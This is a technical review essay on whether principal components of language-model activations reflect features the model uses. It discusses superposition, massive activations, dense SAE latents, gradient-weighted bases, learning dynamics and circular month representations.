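Computing with features is harder than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews two constructions for networks that compute on sparse on/off features in superposition. One handles circuits whose width grows roughly as d^1.5, and the other has a capacity close to d², where d is the network's width. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, d^1.5 is about 110,000 when d is 2,304, or 48 features for every principal component. So the argument from superposition still holds even at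 the lower figure, provided that trained models use this capacity.

### What language models appear to do

The most direct support comes from the output end of the model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. In the paper's experiments, toy networks with weak superposition store only the most frequent features, without overlap, and their loss depends on how often the omitted features occur. Toy networks with strong superposition store all features with overlap, and their loss is inversely proportional to width over a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open models matched the strong case, with loss falling as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

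Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis counts each token as a feature and looks only at the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. Middle layers might be different. A large vocabulary also doesn't require many features. Sixteen yes-or-no properties have 65,536 combinations, enough to give every token its own, and each property could easily have its own perpendicular axis. Tokens surely have more than sixteen properties, but the example shows that a model can distinguish more things than it has features.

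The number of features in an SAE is limited evidence of how many features the model has, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance and an SAE can split one feature into several. Some features may also never be used. Of the 34 million in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 12 million were ever active.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on known features, which let them count how many it represented. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network compressed it into 800 dimensions. They counted a word as represented if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words were linearly recoverable, and another 4,073 were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder. The total of 4,595 words is almost six per dimension.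 However, the network was trained only to retain words, and a language model may not need so many separate features at one layer.

Premise 1 is therefore likely but unproven for the middle layers of language models. In theory a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, small networks do so, and the output head appears to, but none of this is a count of the features in a residual stream. Polysemantic neurons are not proof either, since Shi and colleagues describe small networks that develop them even with enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

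### Dense features can have their own components

Even if premise 1 is true, the argument allows up to d exceptions, and it is possible to say which features they might be. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 evenly packed sparse features, each with a variance of 0.001. Together they contribute a variance of 0.01 in every direction. Now add one uncorrelated feature that is on for half of all tokens, with variance 0.25 along a direction f. The covariance matrix becomes

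C = 0.01 I + 0.25 ffᵀ

PC1 points exactly along f, and 96% of its variance comes from the dense feature. The other 999 components each have a variance of 0.01, and each sparse feature contributes on average one ten-thousandth of a component's variance. Even if an axis pointed exactly along a sparse feature, only 10% of its variance would come from that feature. A large score on this axis would still be a reliable sign of the feature, but the covariance gives no way to identify the axis.

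The triangle has the same structure, with a variance of 0.135 in every direction and an extra 0.16 along f₁. If several dense features are perpendicular, uncorrelated and clearly different in variance, each gets its own component. Otherwise PCA mixes them, as it does with only two features. So the argument from superposition allows for a few readable components at the top of the ranking, followed by a long tail of unreadable ones.

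### Correlated features

Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between correlated features can help to reconstruct them, whereas the usual picture of superposition treats interference as noise. In their network, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were hard to recover when they occurred alone. In real passages, the decoder explained more than half of their variance, because each word helped to reconstruct the others. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it.

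PCA uses the same effect. If a few components capture most of the covariance among many features, projecting onto them reconstructs each feature partly from the features that usually occur with it. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest viewing PCA itself as a form of superposition. In a small test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same circle as PCA when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead.

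A component can therefore be interpretable without corresponding to any single feature. A component that rises with every word about the Beatles would have an obvious label, "the Beatles", and might pass a prediction test. But it would not distinguish "Lennon" from "McCartney", so a model that treats the two names differently must use another direction.

Elhage and colleagues found a further exception in a larger toy network. Within a group of features that often occurred together, the feature directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the network as a whole was in superposition. They suggested that PCA might be justified on a narrow set of inputs that activates only one such group.

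### Few features, or no definite number

Hänni and colleagues take seriously the possibility that premise 1 is false. Most of their survey covers layers with at most d features, where PCA and related methods make the most sense. If a layer has clearly fewer than d features, its activations all lie in a smaller subspace, which would otherwise be a surprising coincidence. As an example, they describe how researchers decomposed the 256-number activations of the chess program AlphaZero into 36 directions, one of which tracked the opponent's developed diagonal moves. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which resembles PCA but allows no negative entries, and chose 36 after trying several numbers.

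Large language models sometimes need their low-variance directions. In the SliceGPT experiments, LLaMA-2 70B became noticeably worse at predicting text without the lowest-variance quarter, so its features probably do not fit into three quarters of its dimensions. There could still be fewer than d features. To test this, Hänni and colleagues propose retraining only the weights going into and out of one layer, then checking whether PCA or a sparse autoencoder finds the same features again. A stable result from PCA would not settle the question, because mixtures of features can be stable too. Even if there are few features, PCA is only guaranteed to find the subspace they span.

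Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that there is a definite number of features to compare with d. Smith accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but not the strong one, and wrote in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title. A chess program may move knights correctly because many of its parts work together, even if no part represents the rule. Larger dictionaries can also inflate the count. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, but a large enough SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape.

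If Smith is right, the millions of directions in an SAE do not establish premise 1. This would weaken the argument from superposition without strengthening the case for principal components. Someone who labels PC7 as a concept also assumes that the concept has a direction, and a rule that the model follows without representing it would have no component either.

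## Large variance and use by the model

In the middle layers of many language models, one direction holds nearly all the variance but has almost nothing to do with the content of the text. This is a problem for anyone who starts with PC1, because PCA ranks directions by variance, and starting there assumes that the directions with the most variance matter most to the model.

### Massive activations

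Massive activations are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect on PCA in ten models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, PC1 alone accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. Training produces this pattern. In the trained Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 5% at the embeddings to 93% by the fourth layer, but is only 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4–5% throughout.

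A few tokens are enough to do this. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, the first activation has length 60 and the others have length 1. The squared lengths add up to 3,600 + 127, and the direction of the first activation accounts for at least 3,600 of that, or 97%, whichever way the others point. This calculation does not subtract the mean, and neither does the analysis by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues in a 2026 paper that Delisle and Tan cite. With 2,048 tokens, the minimum share falls to 64%. In real models, the share also falls as texts get longer. For one layer of Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with texts of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049.

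Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share only falls to 99.7%, presumably because massive activations also occur at other positions. Filtering by length works better there. In an early layer of the related Qwen3-8B, removing the longest 0.8% of activations cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. A PCA on unfiltered activations may therefore mostly describe about 1% of tokens.

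### What PC1 does

Researchers usually explain massive activations in terms of attention sinks. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it, even when none of them is relevant. In that case, most of the weight often goes to a single token, the attention sink. According to Delisle and Tan, early feed-forward layers write the massive activations that implement these sinks.

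PC1 carries little information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, its score correlates with the length of the activation vector at above 0.999. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news article. Average accuracy was 79–86% with the full activations, depending on the model, but 38–40% with PC1 alone, little better than guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

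Yet removing PC1 can severely damage the model's predictions. The table gives the loss in nats per token. One extra nat means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.7 times lower on average.

| Change at the middle layer | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.93 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| PC1 score set to its overall mean | 4.73 | 4.61 | 8.44 | 3.09 |
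| PC1 score set to the mean for that position | 3.93 | 2.60 | 4.44 | 2.76 |
| PC2 removed | 4.22 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Random direction removed | 3.94 | 2.60 | 2.59 | 2.76 |

In three of these four models, one fixed number per position can replace PC1's value almost perfectly. In Llama, "this is the start of the text" is probably a fair description of PC1. Under that description, PC1 comes close to passing the four tests, but it marks a position in the text rather than a concept the text is about.

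Removing PC1 changes the activations far more than removing a random direction does, so comparing the two exaggerates PC1's importance. The same bias applies to PC2, which has the second-largest variance. This makes it more striking that removing PC2 makes no difference in Qwen and slightly improves Gemma's predictions.

Random directions are also a poor control in these layers. A random direction overlaps about equally with every component, so when PC1 holds 97% of the variance, most random directions mainly pick up PC1. In Pythia-6.9B, PC1 explained 21% of the variance in log token position. The best few of 32 random directions did equally well, but random directions perpendicular to PC1 explained at most 2%. A researcher who wants a neutral baseline should remove PC1 first.

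### The dominance factor

PC1 also distorts the standard measure of reconstruction. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the total error splits into two parts:

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_rest

An SAE usually reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, so the fraction of the remaining variance it leaves unexplained is about FVU_total / (1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan call 1 / (1 − w) the dominance factor, which is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs on that model explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

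The same arithmetic applies to PCA, where researchers often keep enough components to retain 99% of the variance. At Qwen's middle layer, PC1 alone would meet that threshold, and the retained subspace would contain almost no information about the text.

PC1 also makes SAE features harder to trust. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can have two features, 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, and activate both equally. The u parts cancel, leaving a sum exactly along v. Since u can be any perpendicular direction, infinitely many such pairs work equally well, and different training runs produce different ones. Removing one of the two features leaves a large error along u, so both look very important in an ablation test. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

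To address this problem, Delisle and Tan set PC1 aside, trained the SAE on the rest, and added PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, up from 4–39.5%. In Pythia-160M, setting aside 2 to 50 components gave roughly the same result as setting aside one, so the problem comes from PC1 and not from large components in general. PC1 is stable and easy to compute, which makes it useful for cleaning up activations even where it represents no concept. A direction with a large ablation effect is not necessarily a feature, because it may only have been cancelling out another direction.

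### Dense features outside the top components

A feature that is active on many tokens is more likely than a rare one to get its own principal component. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines such features in Gemma 2 2B. In the paper, a latent is an SAE feature, and it is dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

Dense latents reflect signals in the activations themselves, although many researchers had suspected that they were artefacts of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that the dense latents span from a late layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by equally many ordinary latents did not have this effect. Some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, others distinguish content words from function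 words, and some near the output promote tokens that start with a certain letter. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

Sun and colleagues expected that dense latents might just reconstruct the top principal components. Only one pair of latents did so, in layer after layer. The two pointed in opposite directions and together reconstructed most of PC1, but they had no obvious interpretation. This model does have dense features with clear descriptions, but they overlap little with the top five components. They could still lie along lower-ranked components, which this comparison did not cover.

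Some high-variance directions have almost no direct effect on the output. Earlier work found that a substantial part of an activation's length lies in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. In the late layer that Sun and colleagues examined, about 40% of the dense latents read partly from ten such directions. Removing what one pair of these latents represents made the model's predictions more confident, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed.

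Because of the normalisation, a direction that the output matrix ignores can still affect the prediction. Suppose the activation is 3 along a direction that the output matrix uses and 4 along one that it ignores. Its length is 5, so after normalisation the used part is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the ignored part, it would be 1. A large ignored component can therefore scale down all the token scores and make the prediction less certain, without favouring any token. Measuring only a component's direct effect on token scores would miss this.

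### Features of the activations and features of the model

These cases suggest a distinction between features of the activations, which help describe how activations are distributed, and features of the model, which later computation uses. PCA looks for features of the activations. The two kinds of feature can differ even in a tiny network with no noise, no superposition and no massive activations.

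Consider a network that computes x² from a single number x. Its hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), h₄ = ReLU(−x − 1)

The output is h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄, which is exactly x² at the five whole numbers from −2 to 2.

| x | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | −1.58 | 0.70 | 4 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 1 |
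| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1.58 | 0.70 | 4 |

If the five inputs are equally common, PC1 accounts for 73% of the variance. Its score rises steadily with x, so it is easy to describe accurately. But the output depends only on the direction (1, 1, 2, 2), which is perpendicular to PC1, so removing PC1 would not change any output. PC2 accounts for 24% of the variance and follows x² closely, although it lies 32 degrees from the direction that the output depends on.

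If we keep the hidden layer but change the output to h₁ − h₂, the network computes x instead of x², and PC1 becomes the important component. The activations are the same in both networks, so PCA returns the same components. No method that uses only this layer's activations, including SAEs, can distinguish the two networks.

With ten hidden neurons and one output, the next layer would likewise use one direction and ignore the other nine. Anyone could find that direction by looking at the output weights. This would be much harder in a layer that computes thousands of functions in overlapping groups of neurons, where each group may have only one direction that matters. Activations can also contain relationships from the data that the model never uses, such as a correlation between two inputs that it processes separately.

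Interventions only partly solve this problem. In the example, removing PC1 has no effect, which shows that the model doesn't use it. But interventions are less good at distinguishing the right direction from one close to it. PC2 accounts for 98% of the variance of the output, so removing it has nearly the same effect as removing (1, 1, 2, 2) itself. Later analysis can recover the right directions from the components, since they must be combinations of them. But this is no argument for starting with PCA, because every direction is also a combination of the raw neurons.

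A better reply is to use gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in each activation. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, so PCA on the gradients, without subtracting their mean, immediately finds the right direction.

### Large because it was easy to learn

Variance can also mislead us when the model uses every feature involved. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs at once. The networks learned all the features about equally well, but tended to represent simpler or earlier-learned features more strongly.

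Suppose a layer represents an easy feature with values of +3 and −3 and a hard one with values of +1 and −1, along perpendicular directions. The next layer can weight the easy feature by 1/3 and the hard one by 1, so that both have the same influence. But the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, and an analyst who keeps only PC1 would miss half of what the next layer uses. Filtering out a few odd tokens does not fix this problem, although it does fix the one caused by massive activations.

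### The direction of the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the principal axes of variation between prompts with the prediction direction, which is the predicted token's vector in the output matrix. The study covered 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

Averaged over layers, the prediction direction lies about 84–87 degrees from those axes, and Guda considers this striking. But random directions in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed axis averages 1/d in d dimensions, and for the subspace that k axes span it averages k/d. This gives the following typical angles for the range of widths in the study:

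| Random direction compared with | 2,880 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one axis | 88.9° | 89.1° | 89.4° |
| the span of 4 axes | 87.9° | 88.2° | 88.7° |
| the span of 12 axes | 86.3° | 86.9° | 87.8° |

If 84–87 degrees is the angle between the prediction direction and single axes, the prediction direction is closer to those axes than a random direction would be. At 87 degrees in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine is 11 times the average for a random direction. If 84–87 degrees is instead the angle to the span of a dozen axes, it is close to what a random direction would give. The angle doesn't show, on either reading, that the variance in models lies away from the prediction direction.

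Guda's interventions are better evidence about whether the model uses these components. After removing the prediction direction, Guda ran PCA on the differences between prompts and grouped the components by variance. At every generation step, Guda applied a fixed random rotation to the activation's coordinates within one group, about 70% of the way through the layers. Across ten instruction-tuned models, rotating the highest-variance group (at most 12 components) changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. The output first differed from the original at token 1.2 on average, compared with token 5.6 for the next group and token 22.9 for a random 12-dimensional subspace.

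Scrambling the top group turned 42% of outputs into a different kind of response, such as a request for clarification instead of a story. Scrambling the next group did this in 9% of cases, and the model usually kept the framing but continued with different content.

This is the best evidence so far in favour of the premise, since the components with the most variance between prompts had the fastest effect. But a rotation moves an activation further when more of the activation's length lies in the rotated group, so rotating the high-variance group probably changed the activations more. Guda acknowledges that the random subspace is not an entirely clean control. Also, in one model, GPT-OSS 120B, rotating the top group changed the first token less often (29% of prompts) than rotating the next group (36%).

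The model also uses the low-variance directions. Guda split the large remainder into a part that stays nearly constant during generation and a part that changes, and rotated the directions of the changing part at every step. This raised the share of failed outputs from under 9% to 92%. Each of these directions has little variance, but the model needs them collectively, which fits the SliceGPT results.

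### Combining variance with gradients

A direction matters to the output if activations vary along it and the output responds to that variation. Variance measures only how much the activations vary, so it has to be combined with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a change along the direction. Suppose direction A has variance 9 and an average squared gradient of 0.01, while direction B has 1 for both. To a first approximation, A contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the output and B contributes 1 × 1 = 1. PCA would rank A first, even though B contributes about eleven times as much.

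To handle all directions at once, let C be the covariance of the activations and G the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient. The eigenvalues of the product CG measure variance and sensitivity together. Unlike PCA, they don't depend on the units of the coordinates. Doubling a coordinate multiplies its variance by four and divides its squared gradient by four, so their product stays the same. For the x² network, the only nonzero eigenvalue of CG is 2.8, which equals the variance of the output.

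*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) builds on the same idea. Its method drops directions along which the activations don't vary, aligns the remaining axes with the directions that most affect the next layer, and scales each axis by its importance to later computation. The method found axes that interacted more sparsely than principal components did in small networks for modular addition and image classification, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models. Knowing which directions affect later computation is therefore not enough for interpretability, at least in this form. Like PCA, the method cannot undo superposition.

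Gradients can also understate how much a model depends on massive activations. Take an activation of (3,000, 50), which normalisation turns into about (1, 0.017). Increasing the first number by 10% barely changes the normalised result, so the gradient along the massive direction is close to zero. Setting the first number to zero changes the result to (0, 1), a completely different input to the next layer. A ranking by gradients could therefore put PC1 near the bottom at these tokens, even though removing it causes severe damage. A claim about what the model uses should specify whether it refers to the effect of small changes or of complete removal.

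### Following directions through the layers

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose a basis that depends on how activations change from layer to layer. They treat depth as time. At each layer, they compute a fixed list of functions of the activation, Ψ(x), and fit one linear rule for all layers:

Ψ(next x) ≈ A Ψ(x) + B u

Here u is the output of the attention block, which is treated as an outside input. The eigenvectors of A are called Koopman modes. Without outside input, a layer only multiplies each mode by its eigenvalue. These eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating them shrinks with the square root of the sample size if the functions in Ψ satisfy certain conditions.

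Koopman modes need not be perpendicular, so principal components, which always are, may not match them. Suppose each layer replaces (x₁, x₂) by (0.9x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂) and adds independent noise of variance 1 to both numbers. One mode is (1, 0), which is multiplied by 0.9 at each layer. The other is (1, −0.4), which is halved to (0.5, −0.2). The modes are 22 degrees apart. After many layers, PC1 of the activations lies 3 degrees from (1, 0), but PC2 lies 65 degrees from the nearest mode, (1, −0.4). Even unlimited data would not make PC2 match that mode, because PC2 has to be perpendicular to PC1.

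Dhor and Chen prove more generally that if the eigenvalues of A are all different and its eigenvectors are not perpendicular, the modes and the principal components cannot all coincide. They measured how far the modes were from perpendicular with a condition number, which is 1 for perpendicular modes. It was 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma-2-2B and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The theorem applies to PCA on the functions Ψ, with random outside inputs, so it does not directly cover PCA on the residual stream of a real model.

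It also does not imply that the modes are more useful, and in one direct comparison they were less useful than principal components. Dhor and Chen used sentences such as one in which Alice gives Bob a snack and the model has to name the recipient. They measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell when they removed directions from its activations. Removing eight principal components eliminated 60% of the preference, compared with 25% for eight modes. The modes still did better than random directions, and the gap between PCA and the modes shrank by a factor of about four when they measured effects on more distant layers. Some of PCA's advantage may come from making a larger change to the activations, since by the Karhunen–Loève theorem no other eight directions remove as much variance.

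## How the statistics of text shape the components

The best theoretical argument for principal components is based on how models learn, rather than on how much variance the components explain. In some simple models, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors of a matrix of statistics one after another, starting with the strongest. PCA on the trained model then recovers these eigenvectors in the order the model learned them.

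### Learning one distinction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training equations for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices, one after the other, and applies no nonlinear function. Given an item, such as a canary, the network learns to output the item's properties. If the items are equally common and the initial weights are small, training depends only on the table of which items have which properties. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength s.

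Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. Every item has three properties. Two animals or two plants share two of them, and an animal and a plant share one. The eigenvalues of this table of shared properties are 7, 3, 1 and 1, and their square roots are the strengths of the modes. A mode of strength s takes about (1/s) ln(s/ε) to learn, where ε is its initial strength, here 0.001.

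| Distinction | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength s | Time to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (all can grow) | +, +, +, + | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| animal or plant | +, +, −, − | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| bird or fish | +, −, 0, 0 | 1 | 6.9 |
| tree or flower | 0, 0, +, − | 1 | 6.9 |

Each mode stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly to its full strength s, so the network learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon. In the hidden layer, an item's coordinates are its values in these patterns, each scaled by √s, but the whole layer is rotated at random, so every hidden neuron mixes all the distinctions, differently in each training run. PCA undoes the rotation. Subtracting the mean removes the first pattern, which is the same for all items, so PC1 separates animals from plants.

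In this setting, the principal components are readable, unlike the neurons, but this depends on the initial weights being small. The hidden layer of Baldi and Hornik's linear autoencoder could end up with any invertible mixture of the components, and small initial weights narrow this down to a rotation. When Saxe and colleagues started from large weights, two networks learned the same task but represented different items as similar, so PCA would not have found the same components in both.

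The last two modes also have equal strength, so PCA could just as well return their sum, which groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. Some categories are too small to get a mode. In a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network learns a category only if its number of items times its number of properties exceeds about 1,265. It would learn a category with 40 of each (1,600) but not one with 30 of each (900).

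### Modes of word co-occurrence

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the same kind of learning in a model of real text. They studied word2vec, an algorithm that trains word embeddings so that words that often appear near each other have large dot products. The relevant table compares how often words i and j occur together, P_ij, with what chance would predict from their separate frequencies:

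M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry of M is 0 if the two words are independent and 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance predicts. With a simplified loss, training amounts to minimising ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where the rows of W are the word vectors. The best W with d dimensions uses the top d eigenvectors of M. If the initial weights are small, the vectors grow along one eigenvector at a time, and the finished vectors have these eigenvectors as their principal components. For random initial weights, the derivation is not yet a full proof. After training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model did almost as well as word2vec, solving 65.1% of a standard set of word analogies compared with 68.0%.

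The researchers listed the words closest to some of the components. These are the first few for word2vec:

| Component | Closest words | Apparent topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | biography |
| PC2 | government, council, national | government |
| PC3 | adjacent, located, built | geography |
| PC11 | combat, enemy, offensive | war |
| PC100 | il, northern, di, worker | none |

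The top components are surprisingly readable, given that PCA does not optimize for readability. But such lists cover only one end of each component, and nobody tested whether the label "biography" predicts a new word's score on PC1. The labels are also broad topics, and narrower concepts were spread over several components. Verb tense, for example, had no component of its own. The average difference between pairs like "went" and "going" lay mostly along a handful of components, many of them related to history or change over time.

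The argument also applies more to training than to the finished model. The loss depends only on WWᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate all the word vectors together. The components are special because the model learned them one by one, but once trained, it makes the same predictions in any rotated basis. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* takes a similar approach to next-token prediction, again with a simplified model. A real language model has nonlinear layers and gives a word different activations in different contexts, so it may not learn components one by one as cleanly.

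### Why distance produces waves

The modes in these examples are readable because the data fall into groups. Saxe and colleagues also worked out the modes for items arranged in a ring, where neighbours share the most properties. Those modes are sine and cosine waves, which are much harder to read as concepts.

The twelve months show why. PCA can start from the table of dot products between the months' activations, because each eigenvector of this table lists the months' scores on one component. Suppose that the dot product of two months depends only on the number of months d between them, and call it c(d). Going backwards counts as negative, so c(−d) = c(d). Now multiply the table by a wave with k cycles per year, whose value at month m is cos(30°km). The result at month m is

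Σ c(d) cos(30°k(m + d)) = cos(30°km) Σ c(d) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°km) Σ c(d) sin(30°kd)

where the sums run over all twelve values of d. The last sum is zero because the terms for d and −d cancel. What remains is the original wave times a constant, λ_k = Σ c(d) cos(30°kd), so the wave is an eigenvector. The same calculation with a sine wave gives the same λ_k. The eigenvalues therefore come in equal pairs, except for k = 6, where the sine wave is zero at every month.

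For example, let c(d) be 1 for a month with itself and halve with every month of distance. After subtracting the mean, the components are as follows:

| Components | Cycles per year | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 and PC2 | 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| PC3 and PC4 | 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| PC5 and PC6 | 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| PC7 and PC8 | 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| PC9 and PC10 | 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
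| PC11 | 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a ring with the months in order. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the angle of the axes is arbitrary. An analyst will probably label PC1 "winter or summer" if it points at January, and "spring or autumn" if it points at April. Either label would predict the scores well, which makes an arbitrary axis look like a feature.

PC3 is even more misleading. With its peak at January, it gives July the same high score and gives April and October the same low one. This makes it look polysemantic, but there is no superposition here. January and July score the same only because the second wave repeats every six months.

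The link between principal components and waves does not depend on anything specific to language. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link for physical systems on a regular grid. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends it to other symmetries. For instance, if similarity depends only on the angle between points on a sphere, the tied components come in groups of three, five, seven and so on.

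### Rings and lines in real text

Real text is close to this ideal. Storan and colleagues counted how often the names of the months occur together in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the distance between two months explained 87% of the variation. The first four eigenvalues formed two approximate pairs. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, compared with 30 and 60 for a perfect ring. The theory does not predict the angle of the axes, so they rotated each plane to fit before comparing the predicted positions with the real ones. The average cosine between them was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels.

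Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the ring of months both in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Even after they replaced the co-occurrence counts between months with the counts expected by chance, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the ring. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence that the ring as a whole reflects the time of year, which affects a large part of the vocabulary.

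Years form a line instead of a ring. Their components are also waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. In the Wikipedia embeddings, plotting one component against another gives smooth looping curves with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about those years. No single component represents the year, but a linear readout can recover it by combining several waves, and adding higher-frequency waves makes the date more precise.

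Individual components can still be readable in such data if some other property stands out. When Karkada and colleagues ran PCA on Gemma's activations for the US states, PC1 mainly picked out two-token names, such as New York, and the map-like waves appeared in later components. Storan and colleagues analysed Mistral Large 2's activations for 188 stars and constellations. PC1 largely separated stars from constellations, and most of the next few components were the waves that the theory predicts for a sphere. In both cases, the easily labelled component reflected a difference between two kinds of items rather than their positions on the map or in the sky.

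### Circles that models use

None of this shows that a language model uses a ring. The best-known test is by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To find their circles, they grouped directions in an SAE's dictionary that pointed in similar ways and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They then applied PCA to these reconstructions rather than to ordinary activations, where months and weekdays would contribute little variance because they are rare.

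In GPT-2 small, one group contained the days of the week and another the months, each arranged in order around a circle. The circles usually appeared on PC2 and PC3. PC1 tracked how strongly the group was active, which also set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was more like a cone. Mistral 7B had similar circles.

The researchers also asked whether these circles were just pairs of ordinary features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. A circle can't be split into independent parts because a high score on one axis forces the score on the other to be near zero. For the days of the week, the two axes still shared about 0.95 bits of information under the best rotation, so the plane counts as a single feature under this definition.

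In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, an earlier version of the paper, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the circles by asking questions that involve going round them, such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
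| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, interventions on the circles gave evidence that the models use them to work out the answer. The calendar circles are therefore one of the stronger examples of an interpretable structure that PCA can display, though the evidence supports interpreting the plane as a whole, not its individual axes.

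### Waves or local pieces

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a more practical task, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, and attention heads twist the curve to compute how much room is left. Each SAE feature for the count is active over a limited range, like a place cell in an animal's brain that responds to one location. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped features in open models, and adds that automatic labels often miss what these features do.

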